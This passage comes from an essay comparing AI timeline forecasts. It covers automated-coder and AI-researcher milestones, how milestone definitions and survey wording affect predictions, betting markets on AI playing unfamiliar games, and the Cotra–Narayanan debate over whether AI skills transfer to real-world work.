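This gives a date around May 2028. Nothing in the calculation asks whether the coder could learn another job.

A limit on transfer could still affect the forecast if AI never masters some kinds of coding. If people still had to do 10% of the work at their usual speed, Amdahl's law would cap uplift at 10, so it would never reach a threshold of 20. The AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that some work would always be left to people, and its full model assumes that AI can eventually do every coding task. That seems reasonable for code, which has plentiful data and quick checks, but it is a much larger assumption for "virtually all cognitive tasks". Lifland also thinks that modelling data shortages properly would probably lengthen the forecast a bit.

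By November the group had come to expect much faster AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows things down much.

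Other forecasters drew weaker conclusions. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives the same milestone a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds company data to an argument close to the sceptics' complaint about checkable work. He argues that the popular forecasts rely on tasks that a computer can mark, whereas data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work. He says the task lengths in OpenAI's internal data, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

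In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author expects that by the end of 2026 AI will complete, half the time, some programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades. These tasks are easy to check and require little new thinking. Yet the author puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly less than 30%, up from about 15%. The author evidently doesn't expect an enormous advantage at one sort of programming to carry over quickly to the whole job of AI research.

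### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Even one forecaster's odds on a single date vary with the milestone. In January 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave separate odds for several milestones by the end of the year. She gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She gave 5% to an AI better than the leading expert in every field, and 2.5% to AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, repairing their own machines. Someone who reported any one of these as her forecast for "AGI" could be off by a factor of four, even if they quoted the number correctly.

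| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 |
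| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | A little under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra, Planned Obsolescence | January 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Cotra, Planned Obsolescence | January 2026 | Better than every leading expert | 5% by the end of 2026 |

Definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts. New evidence and different judgements can affect a forecast more than a change of milestone does. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland were two years apart on the same milestone, and by November both expected a seemingly harder one to arrive earlier than they had forecast for the first. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil were 36 years apart on a question with identical wording.

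Wording can matter even more in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when this would be true of every occupation. The median forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is made of tasks, most of that 69-year gap probably reflects how people respond to the questions. The forecasts are old, as the survey dates from 2023, but the problem with wording remains.

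The better networks transfer what they learn to new work, the less the definition of AGI should matter. If they learn new work as easily as people do, a system that can replace AI researchers should be able to replace accountants, lawyers and procurement officers soon afterwards. The milestones would then arrive close together, and it would matter little which one is called AGI. If transfer is weak, they could arrive years apart. In Habryka's dialogue, Erdil expected AI to meet the various criteria for AGI at different times, so that it could pass for a person in casual conversation but could not do an ordinary job. Cotra also expected some gap, but thought AI would meet all the plausible definitions within a few years.

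### Bets on unfamiliar games

The shooter test became a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events and the price implies a probability. For the answer to *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* to be yes, an AI had to reach human level before 2026 after an hour in one game of a type it had never played. In doubtful cases, the question's creator would ask three people who knew the game and go with the majority.

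The rules were easier than Cotra's test in one important respect, because the AI did not need to have trained on other video games. A language model that had only read about shooters could qualify. Even so, the probability on Manifold was 39% in April 2025 and had fallen to 26% by about July. Only 56 people had traded by then, so the prices are at best a rough guide to opinion.

A larger Manifold market, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*, covers a broader ability. The AI must handle more than half of a wide range of games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. Programmers get a few days to connect it to each game, but it gets no practice beforehand. It must play at least as well as an unpractised amateur and then improve at a comparable rate, though learning ten times more slowly would be acceptable.

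Manifold traders put the probability at 65% in January 2025, 57% that December and 47% by about April 2026. They became more doubtful about games even as forecasts for automated coding moved earlier. Their comments suggest that one reason is that many games keep running while a slow model decides what to do. The market's rules don't specify whether a game may pause. This could decide the outcome, because GPT-6 Astra later did far better at minigames when they paused for it than when they ran at full speed.

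The April price predates Astra and its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's preferred harness. Those results should raise the estimate somewhat, though perhaps by less than they seem to, because the ARC games are short and turn-based.

Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is a forecasting question about learning a single game in less than 30 minutes. In November 2025, its forecasters' estimate was April 2026. The same page gave May 2029 as the estimate for an AI agent winning the puzzle game Portal 2 on its first run, with a range from April 2027 to October 2032. Both games are old and well documented, so success in either would be weaker evidence of transfer than success in a randomly chosen game.

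Cotra still uses games as a measure of in-context learning. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she says the important test is how far an agent can experiment and improve over several hours without a game-specific harness. By August 2026, she thought her easier gaming prediction, about Pokémon, had come true. Her harder prediction was that AI would match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2, and she did not think any system had done that.

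### Testing transfer outside games

In a 2025 exchange with Cotra, Narayanan proposed comparing whole worldviews, each with a collection of predictions, and judging which one events fit better. He does not think forecasts with exact yes-or-no answers are enough. Here the comparison is between Narayanan's view that AI has to learn many jobs inside real organisations and Cotra's view that simulations and a company's internal work might be enough.

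Good transfer would count heavily in favour of Cotra's view. Narayanan would be most convinced by an experiment in which developers create a real-world ability purely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving a car, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He also suggested teaching a model an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook. Cotra knew of an attempt at this but found it unsatisfying because the model did not become fluent, and Narayanan agreed that human-level fluency should be the standard.

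Narayanan and Cotra also disagreed about why agents are unreliable. Narayanan separated capability from reliability, and thought making agents reliable would most likely take a long time. Cotra suspected that models lack a couple of particular abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning without huge amounts of data. She argued that once those abilities reach human level, reliability could improve across many jobs without separate training for each. Narayanan accepted that this was possible.

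His own small test is to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model. He lets it choose first and wins every time. One model said he must be winning because he was good at reading robot minds. It had apparently learned a lot about the game without understanding that taking turns in a chat ruins it. o3-mini did somewhat better. It recognised that he was choosing moves to beat it, but was still confused about the turns. These models are all old now, and developers could easily train a new one on this mistake, so the test is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

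Cotra's 2026 predictions offer a more practical test. In January she thought that by the end of the year AI could probably organise a child's birthday party, but probably not a wedding for 100 guests. In August she judged the party unclear and the wedding still far off. By then, AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics. It had passed her software forecasts even sooner, as she acknowledged in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). This uneven progress fits Narayanan's expectations better than it fits strong transfer from checkable work, although perhaps nobody has put much effort into building an AI wedding planner.

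The evidence might appear first inside an AI company, where outsiders won't see it. Cotra asked how Narayanan's views would change if records showed that such companies had begun to defer to AI in many areas, letting it lead teams, move significant amounts of money and handle procurement decisions. He said they would change substantially, and that he strongly supported requiring companies to disclose this kind of information.
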